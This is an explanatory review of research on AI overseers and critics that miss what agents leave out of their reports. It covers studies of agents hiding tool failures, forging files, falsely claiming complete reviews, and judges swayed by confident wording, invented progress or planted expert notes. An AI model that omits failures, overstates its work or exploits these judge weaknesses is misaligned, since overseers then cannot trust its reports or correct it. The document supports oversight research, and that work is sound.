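# Training AI overseers to ask about what an agent left out

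## What can be missing from an AI agent's report, and who is supposed to notice?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own. It plans, runs programs, edits files and searches the web, sometimes for hours, then writes a report for whoever set the task. That reader, the *overseer*, must decide whether to trust the work, usually with far less time than the agent spent and often with less knowledge of the subject. The overseer may be a person, but increasingly it is another AI model, because agents now produce more than people can read.

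A *critic* is a model that names faults in an output or asks questions about it. A *judge*, which may be a model or a person, gives the output a verdict or score. Some setups add an opponent, as in debate, where two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Judges also help train agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. If the judge who sets the reward sees only the report, training can reinforce whatever makes reports look good, including leaving out what went wrong.

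In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a "performer" model work through 14 consulting tasks for a startup, while a "supervisor" model gave feedback after each attempt and kept a running score of its trust in the performer. A separate auditor then read the entire history, because some misrepresentation can be detected only by comparing early statements with later ones.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions of ordinary software development and found that coding agents' reports mentioned about one in eleven of their actions. Much of what they left out is harmless to omit, and overseers wouldn't want a line for every file the agent opened. Because every report has to leave things out, harmful omissions are hard to define, let alone find.

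### A worked example

Suppose a company asks an agent to improve a model that sorts customer complaints by topic. The agent reports that accuracy rose from 81% to 86%, and it puts the gain in the title, a chart and the last line. It does not mention that, before the second measurement, it dropped two data files that kept causing errors. When the overseer asks whether there was anything unusual about the data, the agent replies that good data is essential to any such project and that it followed standard practice. Its only comment on whether the gain will last is that improvements of this kind generally carry over to new complaints.

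Every number in that report may be correct, and the model may still be no better than before. Suppose the original test set held 1,000 complaints, of which the old model sorted 810 correctly, or 81%. Suppose also that the two files held 100 unusually hard complaints, of which it sorted only 40 correctly. Without those files, the same old model gets 770 out of 900, or 86%.

The agent's silence about the two files is an *omission*, which is a failure to report relevant information that the agent had or should have had. This includes the case where the agent never checked whether the files loaded. Its answer about the data is an *evasion*, a reply that does not answer the question. An overseer can only get an evasion by asking something. The sentence about the gain lasting is a *thin argument*, a claim with too little support for how much depends on it. The company is about to replace its old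 model because of this claim, so the claim needs more support than a passing remark would.

*Emphasis* is whatever the output makes prominent through position, length, repetition or confident wording. Emphasis isn't a fault in itself, since a good report also puts its main result first. In the example, it draws the reader's attention to the five percentage points and away from the files.

A *commission* is an error in what the agent wrote, something added or altered. If the agent had written that it tested the new model on all the data, that would be a commission, and an overseer with the log could catch it by comparing the sentence with the record. The example contains no false sentence to check this way.

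Lawyers also distinguish between pure omissions and half-truths. A US securities rule forbids leaving out material facts when the omission makes a company's statements misleading. Sotomayor (2024), in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners, L.P.*, held for a unanimous Supreme Court that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The court, as quoted in the Jim Hamilton Blog (2024), defined a *pure omission* as silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning, and a *half-truth* as a statement that is true as far as it goes but leaves out critical qualifying information. In the court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

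The agent's 86% figure is a half-truth. If the agent had noticed a security hole on the company's server and never mentioned it, that would be a pure omission. An overseer has a better chance of catching the half-truth because it can ask what the 86% is a percentage of, whereas nothing in the report would prompt a question about the security hole.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, classifies selective emphasis separately from omission, under "pragmatic distortion", which covers true statements that mislead through framing or implication. In practice the two depend on each other. The agent's chart misleads only because its account leaves out the files. The taxonomy also distinguishes misleading behaviour from strategic deception in pursuit of a goal. None of the definitions above requires intent, which makes them easier for an overseer to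 apply, since it can read reports and logs far more easily than intentions.

### Do agents really do this?

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that no agent could properly complete. The researchers broke tools, supplied useless files or asked for documents that did not exist. Nothing in the instructions encouraged lying. A judge model then checked whether the agent's final response disclosed the problem. The term "upward deception" comes from management research on subordinates who hide bad news from their superiors.

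| What was wrong | What counted as deceptive | Average rate, 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| No working tool to read the file | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| File lacked the needed information | Answering without reporting the lack | 76.4% |
| File unreadable, with a similarly named decoy beside it | Answering from the decoy without disclosing the failure | 53.6% |
| No tool to download the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% |
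| File did not exist online | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% |

In the download tasks, agents forged the file in 22.3% of cases when the download tool was missing and 45.0% when the file did not exist. Behavior varied widely between models, and between tasks for the same model. GPT-5, which OpenAI had engineered to deceive less, never hid the failure when the file did not exist, but hid it 72.5% of the time when only the download tool was missing.

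Guo and colleagues define the behaviour with an inequality:

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the final report, τ is the full log of what happened, and Φ is a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds only when Φ scores the report as a success and the log as a failure. This criterion is clear-cut and does not depend on intent, but it is coarse. Because Φ has only two values, it cannot represent a real success with an undisclosed catch, and much of what an overseer needs to know is about such catches.

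Telling agents not to guess and to report anything abnormal reduced deception but did not eliminate it. In the three models tested this way, the deception rate fell from 63.8% to 25.0%, from 83.3% to 50.0% and from 77.5% to 30.0%. A fixed answer format such as multiple choice leaves no place to report that a file would not open, and no longer requiring one also cut the rate in all three models, by between 22.5 and 40 percentage points.

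Newer models also leave work undone without reporting it, even when nothing has been sabotaged. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 newer models to review collections of files, all of which they could access. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. The split varied by model. Claude Opus 5 made 36 false claims of completeness in 100 runs and never left a gap unmentioned, while Grok-4.6 made 8 false claims and left 54 gaps unmentioned. An overseer that checked only for false statements would catch many of Opus 5's misleading reports but miss most of Grok-4.6's.

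*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares neutral versions of 1,532 tasks with versions that add pressure, a reward, an opportunity to go unchecked, or a conflict between goals. The additions raised the mean deception rate across nine models from about 10% to 51% in tasks with tools, from about 10% to 37% in coding, and from 31% to 87% in long workflows where facts changed along the way.

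The test for deception was strict. A run counted only if:

- outside evidence could establish the truth;
- the agent had the relevant facts before it reported;
- the report conflicted with them on something that mattered;
- the conflict could mislead the reader;
- neither an ordinary mistake nor an openly reported failure explained it.

The higher figures need careful interpretation because some inducements come close to instructing the agent to lie. In one, the agent is told that users can't review the files and that it should just return the download location. In another, it is told to mark the ticket as completed. An agent that complies has misled somebody, but partly because it was following instructions. The neutral rates are a better guide to what an overseer will see in ordinary use, and the neutral rate on long workflows is still 31%.

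Xu and colleagues also remark that agents more often withhold constraints, overstate completion or rely on outdated conclusions than make up facts. In one of their cases, an agent learned that the document authorising an aircraft's release was no longer valid and updated its own records, but then requested the release based on that document without mentioning the change. The remark is based on three such case studies rather than a count.

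*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, while 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken. This supports the claim that agents overstate their work, but it provides little evidence about what they withhold, since users can only challenge a claim they have read.

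The best measurement of withholding comes from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked a model 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, giving it either the full record of the work or only the agent's reports. It answered 92.7% correctly with the record and 52.0% with the reports. The agents themselves answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly. Ryan Greenblatt describes the same thing from daily use in an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. When an agent has claimed to be finished and he asks whether it completed the full instructions, it typically answers that it did not.

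So asking can often bring out the missing information. But whoever wrote the questions in that experiment had seen the full record and knew what had happened. An overseer with only the report has to work out what to ask without that knowledge.

### How to score an overseer

Researchers test whether an overseer notices gaps by removing facts from an output on purpose, so that they know what a good overseer should find. Each removed fact is called a *planted omission*. A critic's *detection rate* is the share of reports with planted omissions that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound reports that it flags. Both rates matter, because a critic that wrote "something may be missing" under every report would have a detection rate of 100%. If a critic flags eight of ten faulty reports and eight of ten sound ones, both rates are 80%, and its flags don't help anyone tell the faulty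 reports from the sound ones.

If one critic flags eight in ten faulty reports and eight in ten sound ones, a second critic that flags four in ten faulty reports and one in ten sound ones is far more useful, even though it catches half as many faulty reports. Among 100 reports of which ten have a gap, the first critic would be expected to raise 80 flags, 72 of them wrong. The second would raise 13, with 9 wrong.

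Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges on medical notes with planted omissions. Two of their judge designs flagged 40% and 42% of the faulty notes, but both also flagged 32% of the perfect ones. On another set of clinical texts, where the faults were wrong statements rather than omissions, adding an instruction to check for completeness raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%. It also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%, and the judge was no better at telling faulty texts from sound ones. These rates come from medical texts and from judges with little room to reason before answering, so they may not carry over to agents' reports, but detection and false-alarm rates still need to be read together there.

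*Paired discrimination* measures how well a judge distinguishes faulty reports from sound ones, regardless of how strict the judge is in general. The judge scores pairs of reports that are identical except for a fault in one, and the measure is the share of pairs in which the faulty report gets the lower score, with ties counting as half. If the faulty report scores lower in five of ten pairs, the same in four and higher in one, the result is (5 + 4 × ½) / 10 = 0.7. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does giving every report 8 out of 10. By this measure, the judges in the medical study did much worse on omissions than on commissions.

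Outside an experiment, an overseer has one report and no complete version to compare it with. A judge can therefore do well on pairs and still fail to tell from a single report whether anything is missing. For this reason, Fox and colleagues treat performance on pairs as a ceiling on a judge's ability, and use detection and false alarms on single notes to decide whether anyone could rely on the judge.

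## Do current critics miss omissions more often than errors?

Three recent experiments compared how often AI models found omissions and errors planted in the same kind of material. In all three, the models found omissions less often. The gap varies a good deal between models, and none of the experiments used an agent's report, so applying the results to agents requires some caution.

### Lines deleted from a text

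*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests the easiest version of the task, in which the model has both the complete text and the incomplete one. The model gets a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and must list exactly the missing lines. The documents are poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A simple program could solve all 4,302 cases by comparing the two texts.

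The score was F1, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P (precision) is the share of the lines the model listed that really were missing, and R (recall) is the share of the missing lines that the model listed. A model that copied an entire poem would list every missing line, but nine in ten of its lines would be wrong, so its F1 would be about 18%.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
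|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 58.7% | 29.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% |

None of the 14 models scored above 40% on pull requests. Letting a model reason before it answered helped a little, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9% to 69.6%. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. That is a bad sign for oversight, where a single missing fact may be important. But part of the effect may come from the measure, because a few wrong guesses lower precision more when few lines are missing.

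Fu and colleagues also tested whether three of the models could find insertions. They added lines from *Harry Potter* to the poems and pull requests, about as often as they had deleted lines before, and asked the models to find them. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. The same models had scored 30.2% to 73.5% on poems and 29.0% to 35.7% on pull requests when looking for deletions.

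This comparison probably exaggerates the gap between detecting omissions and detecting insertions. A sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a code change even to a reader who has never seen the original, while the deleted lines were ordinary. For poems, inserting extra verse by the same poet would have been a fairer test.

A newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, has also nearly solved two of the benchmark's three domains. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about making evaluations reproducible, rebuilt the test from its published description in two ways and ran the model on both versions. It scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers each time. On pull requests it scored 23.4% in one version and 44.7% in the other. The code score depends so heavily on how the test is built that it's hard to tell whether there has been any progress.

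Even a perfect score on this benchmark would leave the main question open. Fu and colleagues point out that it tests only whether a model notices deleted text when it can also see the original. They add that a model could solve it and still fail to notice missing evidence or a missing step in an argument.

### Facts removed from medical notes

An agent's report summarises its work, so an overseer can't find omissions by comparing the report and log line by line. The medical study by Fox and colleagues comes closer to this situation. Its judges read the transcript of a doctor-patient consultation together with a note summarising it, much as an overseer might read an agent's log and report.

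To plant an omission, the researchers first needed notes with nothing important missing. Notes written by clinicians turned out to be unsuitable. The researchers checked 98 of them, from two public collections, and all 98 differed from their own transcripts in at least one way that mattered, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 such differences per note in the two collections. So they built their own answer key:

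1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and three model critics audited the list. As a check, the researchers ran this method on consultations whose human authors had already written down the facts, and it recovered 646 of 650.
2. The researchers used the list to repair the note. The repaired note became the sound twin in each pair.
3. They then made a faulty copy with a single change, which removed a fact, added something or altered something.
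4. For most of the omissions, models from two different families checked that the edit had worked and that the note still read naturally. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed, mostly because the fact survived somewhere else or the note no longer read well.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs. Fox and colleagues tested judges on 495 of them, 293 with omissions and 202 with commissions. The twins in these pairs are 112 sound notes. In 150 of the omissions the note leaves the fact out entirely, in 86 it keeps a fragment, and in 57 it still states the fact in full somewhere else.

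Grading how much each fact mattered proved difficult. Two leading models grading the same facts without guidance agreed with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, two models from different families reached 0.66.

The eight judge designs covered every combination of three two-way choices. The judge checked either accuracy alone (whether the transcript supports everything in the note) or both accuracy and completeness. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model.

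| What the judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Paired discrimination, commissions | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
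| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges that checked only accuracy predictably missed omissions, since they were not asked to look for them. The four designs that also checked completeness are a fairer test, and the best of them still reached only 0.634 on omissions, against 0.939 on commissions. It scored the note with the missing fact lower than the other note in 43% of the omission pairs, the same in 41%, and higher in 16%.

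The contrast is sharper on single notes. When the researchers asked the judge once for a score covering accuracy and completeness, it flagged 58.7% of the notes with a commission, 4.7% of those with an omission and 5.7% of the sound ones. An overseer relying on those flags would learn nothing about omissions. The researchers had removed a patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, from one note, and the best of the eight designs didn't flag that note in any of three runs.

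Even on omitted facts graded critical, the best design reached only 0.683. It reached 0.568 on the least important ones, though a judge may be right to ignore a minor omission, because a good note can leave out minor facts. It did worst, at 0.526, where the note still stated the fact somewhere else. Those omissions lose the least information, and including them somewhat understates how well the judges notice facts that are missing entirely. On complete removals alone, the best design reached 0.690.

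Fox and colleagues then gave two of the eight prompts, unchanged, to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge that checked only accuracy scored 0.951 on commissions and 0.551 on omissions. The other prompt asked once for a score covering accuracy and completeness:

| Measure | GPT-family judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Paired discrimination, commissions | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.585 | 0.683 |
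| Notes with a commission flagged | 58.7% | 90.9% |
| Notes with an omission flagged | 4.7% | 19.9% |
| Sound notes flagged | 5.7% | 2.1% |

Gemini was still far better at finding commissions, but it flagged notes with an omission more than nine times as often as sound notes. When the researchers counted any score below a perfect 10 as a flag, it caught 44.9% of the omissions with 9.6% false alarms, though they chose that threshold after seeing the scores. The finding that judges can't detect omissions in single notes therefore applies to the GPT-family judge at the settings the researchers used, but judges from both families were better at finding commissions than omissions.

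Reasoning may explain part of the difference between the two judges. The GPT-family judge answered without reasoning, while Gemini ran at the minimal reasoning setting because its provider doesn't let users switch reasoning off.

### Words missing from an answer key

The medical judges had the transcript to check against, but some overseers have only the report and their own knowledge. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers used for grading.

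The researchers used 240 questions about which English words can have a particular meaning. The correct answer keys came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and held three to eight words each. The researchers showed a reviewing model the correct key, the key with two wrong words added, or the key with two correct words removed. The reviewer then named any words to remove or add.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words recovered | Removals per correct key | Additions per correct key |
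|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller reviewers caught wrong words about six or seven times as often as they recovered missing ones. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, seems to have narrowed the gap. But it also added an average of 5.46 unsupported words to keys that were already correct, enough to double the length of a typical key. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so a few of those additions may be right. Even so, its user would have to sort through many suggestions to find the useful ones.

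Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and added a version in which nobody could dispute the answers. The reviewer saw a list of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that was supposed to include every word that fits the rule. The reviewer could find any word missing from the key by checking the list against the rule.

| GPT-5.1 as reviewer | Rule-based keys | WordNet keys |
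|---|---|---|
| Wrong words caught | 94.3% | 85.8% |
| Correct keys from which it removed something | 64.0% | 65.4% |
| Missing words recovered | 63.6% | 56.9% |
| Correct keys to which it added something | 54.4% | 84.2% |

GPT-5.1 detected wrong words and missing words at much more similar rates than the smaller models did. But it also tried to correct most of the keys that had nothing wrong with them. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. For wrong words, that left 30 percentage points on the rule-based keys and 20 on the WordNet keys. For missing words, it left 9 points on the rule-based keys, which is too few to distinguish from zero, and minus 27 on the WordNet keys.

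The subtraction is harsh because it compares naming one particular missing word with adding any word. GPT-5.1 recovered more than half of the missing words, which it is unlikely to have done by guessing. The negative figure shows only that this reviewer's additions to a key are not evidence that the key was incomplete. That still matters because an overseer has to decide from the critic's comments whether to send a report back.

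Chen and colleagues also examined a system in everyday use, with 43,227 scored items and answer keys written by a model. The process that produced the keys included adversarial review. Among the errors that remained, omissions outnumbered wrong entries by ten to one. This could be because reviewers caught wrong entries and missed omissions, or because the model mostly made omissions in the first place.

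### Do people miss omissions too?

Fox and colleagues collected the published figures they could find on people, rather than testing people themselves. In the most relevant study, by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which the researchers had planted faults. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. They did not have the source documents that the AI judges had.

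| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues (2025) | Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages, without the source | About a quarter to a third of omissions caught, and the same for errors |
| Bedi and colleagues (2026) | Clinicians looking for omissions with the source beside them | 50.4% of omissions caught |
| Shen and colleagues (2026) | Twelve radiologists looking for missing words | 61.8% caught on average, with individuals between 42% and 92% |

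The radiologists had an easier task, since a missing word often leaves a sentence that looks wrong on its own. Fox and colleagues also regard the 50.4% as an optimistic upper bound. We can't tell from these figures whether people or models are better at finding omissions, because the tasks differ so much and the comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates.

Only the Biro study directly compares how well people catch omissions and errors. If its result holds more widely, people miss plenty of both but don't have the particular difficulty catching omissions that AI judges showed. An organisation that replaced human reviewers with AI judges might then catch more errors overall while missing a larger share of omissions.

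### Contrary results, and whether newer models would do better

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found the opposite pattern when it tested detection methods on a mental-health chatbot's replies. Fox and colleagues report that its F1 scores were higher for omissions than for invented content, and they attribute the difference to the task and the measure. The measure alone could explain much of the difference, because F1 rises when faults are more common. A judge that flags every reply has an F1 of 67% if half the replies are faulty and 18% if a tenth are, although in both cases it cannot tell faulty replies from sound ones. Comparing F1 across two kinds of fault therefore means little unless both are equally common.

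Other medical work is consistent with Fox and colleagues' results. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) asked three models to judge whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. It measured the chance that a judge would score a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so 0.5 again means guessing. The results ran from 0.49 to 0.56 on one set of answers and from 0.50 to 0.66 on another. The study didn't test commissions, so it shows that judges are weak at detecting omissions but not whether they detect commissions any better. Dahlberg and colleagues (2026), whom Fox and colleagues also cite, did compare the two. Their judge's scores changed about half as much when the researchers deleted material from clinical texts as when they altered it, and this held in three languages.

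A more serious doubt is whether the gap persists when judges can reason. Fox and colleagues ran their eight designs with reasoning switched off and a tight limit on answer length, to match what is practical when checking many notes. When they gave one judge a large reasoning budget on a smaller set of 151 pairs, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670. It also improved on commissions, so the gap didn't close, although only 20 of those pairs were commissions.

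Reasoning made a bigger difference in a related experiment by Chen and colleagues, where models had to write a key instead of reviewing one. Asked to list every word that fits a given rule, GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 67.3% without reasoning and 97.6% with it. A reviewer that reasons would probably find most of the missing words in the rule-based keys too, since it could test each word in turn. When the models had to write tests for a program from a description of what it should do, they had no fixed list to go through, and reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 a great deal and GPT-5.1 not at all. Much of what an agent might leave out resembles this second case, because the overseer has no list of candidates to check.

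All these models are also older than today's best, and omission scores have generally risen with newer and larger models, so current models would very likely beat the figures above. It is less certain that they would also close the gap between omissions and commissions. In the medical study, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the GPT-family judge on both, but the gap between its two scores was only slightly smaller, at 0.28 compared with 0.31.

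Real omissions may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones. Fox and colleagues tried their best basic judge on 261 notes from three commercial products that write up consultations automatically. It flagged 29.9% of the 87 notes in which a panel of models had confirmed an omission, and 9.8% of the 174 in which the panel had found no fault. The judge separated these two groups much more clearly than it did with planted omissions. But the 87 notes contained 284 confirmed faults of all kinds, so the judge may have flagged them for something other than the omission. The results on errors of commission have firmer support, because the same judge scored 0.827 on errors that outside physicians had labelled. No independent set of labelled omissions was available for the same check.

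### Code and agents' reports

Of the tasks that have been measured, code review is the closest to agents' ordinary work. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) had eight models review 100 pull requests and compared their comments with those of human reviewers. No model found more than 31% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised, and the average was about 26% in one of the test's main settings. The scores don't separate wrong code from missing code, so they show only that AI reviewers overlook most of what human reviewers notice. The only evidence on omissions in code is from the pull requests in AbsenceBench, on which every model scored low.

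Omissions are probably harder to find in agents' reports than in medical notes. A medical note is supposed to record nearly everything important in a fairly short conversation. An agent's log can cover hours of work, most of which its report rightly leaves out, so an overseer comparing the report with the log would have to pick out the few omissions that matter. Judges that already raise false alarms on complete medical notes seem likely to raise more on agents' reports.

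Some omissions are much simpler to detect, though. Agents in the study by Smyth and colleagues often claimed to have reviewed a folder of documents but left several unopened. To detect this, the overseer only has to compare the files in the folder with the files the agent opened. If the log records every file opened, an ordinary program can make that comparison without an AI judge.

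## Do critics follow what the agent stresses?

If an overseer's attention follows an agent's emphasis, the agent could hide a problem without writing anything false, simply by giving the overseer something else to look at. It is easy to confuse this worry with two simpler ones, and the evidence for each is different:

- Critics miss gaps, whatever the report stresses. The experiments with medical notes and answer keys support this.
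- Emphasis moves verdicts, so that a judge scores the same work higher when the agent sounds more confident. Several experiments support this too.
- Emphasis decides what critics ask about, so that they ask about what the agent stressed instead of what it left out. The evidence for this is thin and mostly indirect.

If the agent's emphasis affects only the overseer's verdicts, the overseer needs to be trained to score more carefully, but if it also affects which questions the overseer asks, the overseer needs to learn to ask about what the agent didn't stress.

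### Confident wording raises scores

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) is the cleanest test of whether wording changes a judge's verdicts. It studied agents that use websites to book, shop and look things up. A judge model saw the agent's actions, screenshots of the pages and the reasoning the agent wrote before each action, then decided whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers had another model rewrite the reasoning in 800 of these records and left the actions and screenshots unchanged, so any systematic change in the verdicts came from the rewriting.

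Some rewrites changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. Others invented progress, blamed imaginary faults in the website or redefined the task. In one case, an agent that should have booked from 30 March clicked on 31 March, and the judge failed it for choosing the wrong date. When the rewritten reasoning stated that the agent had selected 30 March, the judge passed it.

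The researchers measured how often judges marked failed attempts as successful. Confident wording alone raised this rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Claims of invented progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for two of the nine judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Only the result for confident wording shows the effect of emphasis, because invented progress is a false claim that the judge could have caught by looking at the screenshots.

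The researchers also ran two live agents on 50 tasks. They told one to describe problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. The agents succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate, by 19.6 and 22.9 points. The confident agent may also have admitted less, so this trial doesn't separate the effects of emphasis and omission.

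None of the remedies they tried worked fully:

- **Warning the judge** not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the effect of invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For Pixtral-12B it fell only from 36 to 32.
- **Listing the task's key requirements first** helped some judges, but less consistently.
- **Taking a majority vote** of 32 judgments instead of 4 reduced the effect of confident wording on GPT-4o by about a third, and of invented progress by about a tenth.
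- **Hiding the reasoning** prevents this manipulation altogether, but judges then recognised fewer real successes, by up to 13 points.

The judges that best resisted manipulation also recognised the fewest real successes. The researchers concluded that the remedies mostly made judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from fake.

Presentation also sways AI models that review research papers. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, built a system that rewrote papers' abstracts, discussions and accounts of related work without changing any experiment or number. The system used the AI reviewer's comments on each draft to plan the next one, and scores rose by an average of 1.21 points on a 10-point scale. In 15.8% of the rounds that raised a paper's score, the reviewer gave the higher score even as it described the weaknesses as more serious,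 because the rewrite also made the strengths more prominent.

Medical researchers call misleadingly favourable presentation "spin". *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models, all now old, on 30 spun abstracts and neutral versions of similar length. The abstracts described cancer trials that had failed to show the main benefit they were testing for. In an earlier study, human experts had rated the treatments 0.71 points more beneficial, on a scale of 0 to 10, after reading the spun versions. All 22 models showed a larger difference, including those good at recognising spin when asked to look for it.

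However, that result doesn't separate emphasis from omission. In the example that Yun and colleagues print, the neutral version also includes results that the spun one leaves out, including the death rates. The usual definition of spin covers both. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, counts dropping an unfavourable outcome as spin, along with changing the order of outcomes.

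### Telling a judge what it will find

Whoever sets up the overseer can also add emphasis, by including an earlier reviewer's note in its instructions or hinting at a likely fault. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges the agent's full record and tools to inspect the finished work. They then added a false note saying an expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that it had failed, or that it had succeeded. With the note, the judges reversed 11% to 38% of the verdicts they had got right without it, depending on the judge.

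A further test, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, compared ways of wording the note. The judge read records of failed attempts and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error each one contained. Brown and colleagues then measured how many of the kinds it had not marked were added after it read a note about them. The judge added 46% to 65% of them when told that the errors were present, depending on the grammar of the sentence, but only 22% to 24% when asked to check for them. The test had no answer key for these extra errors, so some may have been real. Still, it seems wiser to ask a critic to check whether anything is missing than to tell it that something is missing.

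False notes also overturned correct verdicts more often in one direction than in the other, as the table shows for all four judges combined.

| Tasks | Note said the work had failed: sound work rejected | Note said the work had succeeded: failed work approved |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Organising files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Fixing software bugs | 21% | 36% |

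On four of the five datasets, it was easier to persuade judges to reject sound work than to approve failed work. Bug fixing was the exception. Brown and colleagues suspect this is partly because those records included tests that the agent's code had passed, which made it harder to persuade a judge to reject the work.

An agent usually stresses its successes, so the right-hand column is closer to the effect it could have by talking up its work. Even those figures may overstate that effect, because the note was in the judge's instructions and cited an expert. A note placed in the middle of the agent's record had about half the effect.

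A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong reversals from 18% to 5%. But it also reduced the share of the judge's initially wrong verdicts that notes corrected, from 30% to 12%.

### Noticing a problem and ruling against it

A judge can investigate properly and still give the wrong verdict. Brown and colleagues classed 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' wrong reversals as cases where the judge investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a new database, then ruled that the agent had failed because an expert had supposedly found so.

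*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found a similar problem without a misleading note. Four models checked claims against evidence and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, the models answered "supported" or "refuted" in 21% to 48% of cases.

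In another version of the test, each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim. When it then picked a side on a conflicting claim, its own list often included evidence for the other side:

| Model | Cases where it had listed contrary evidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13 of 37 |

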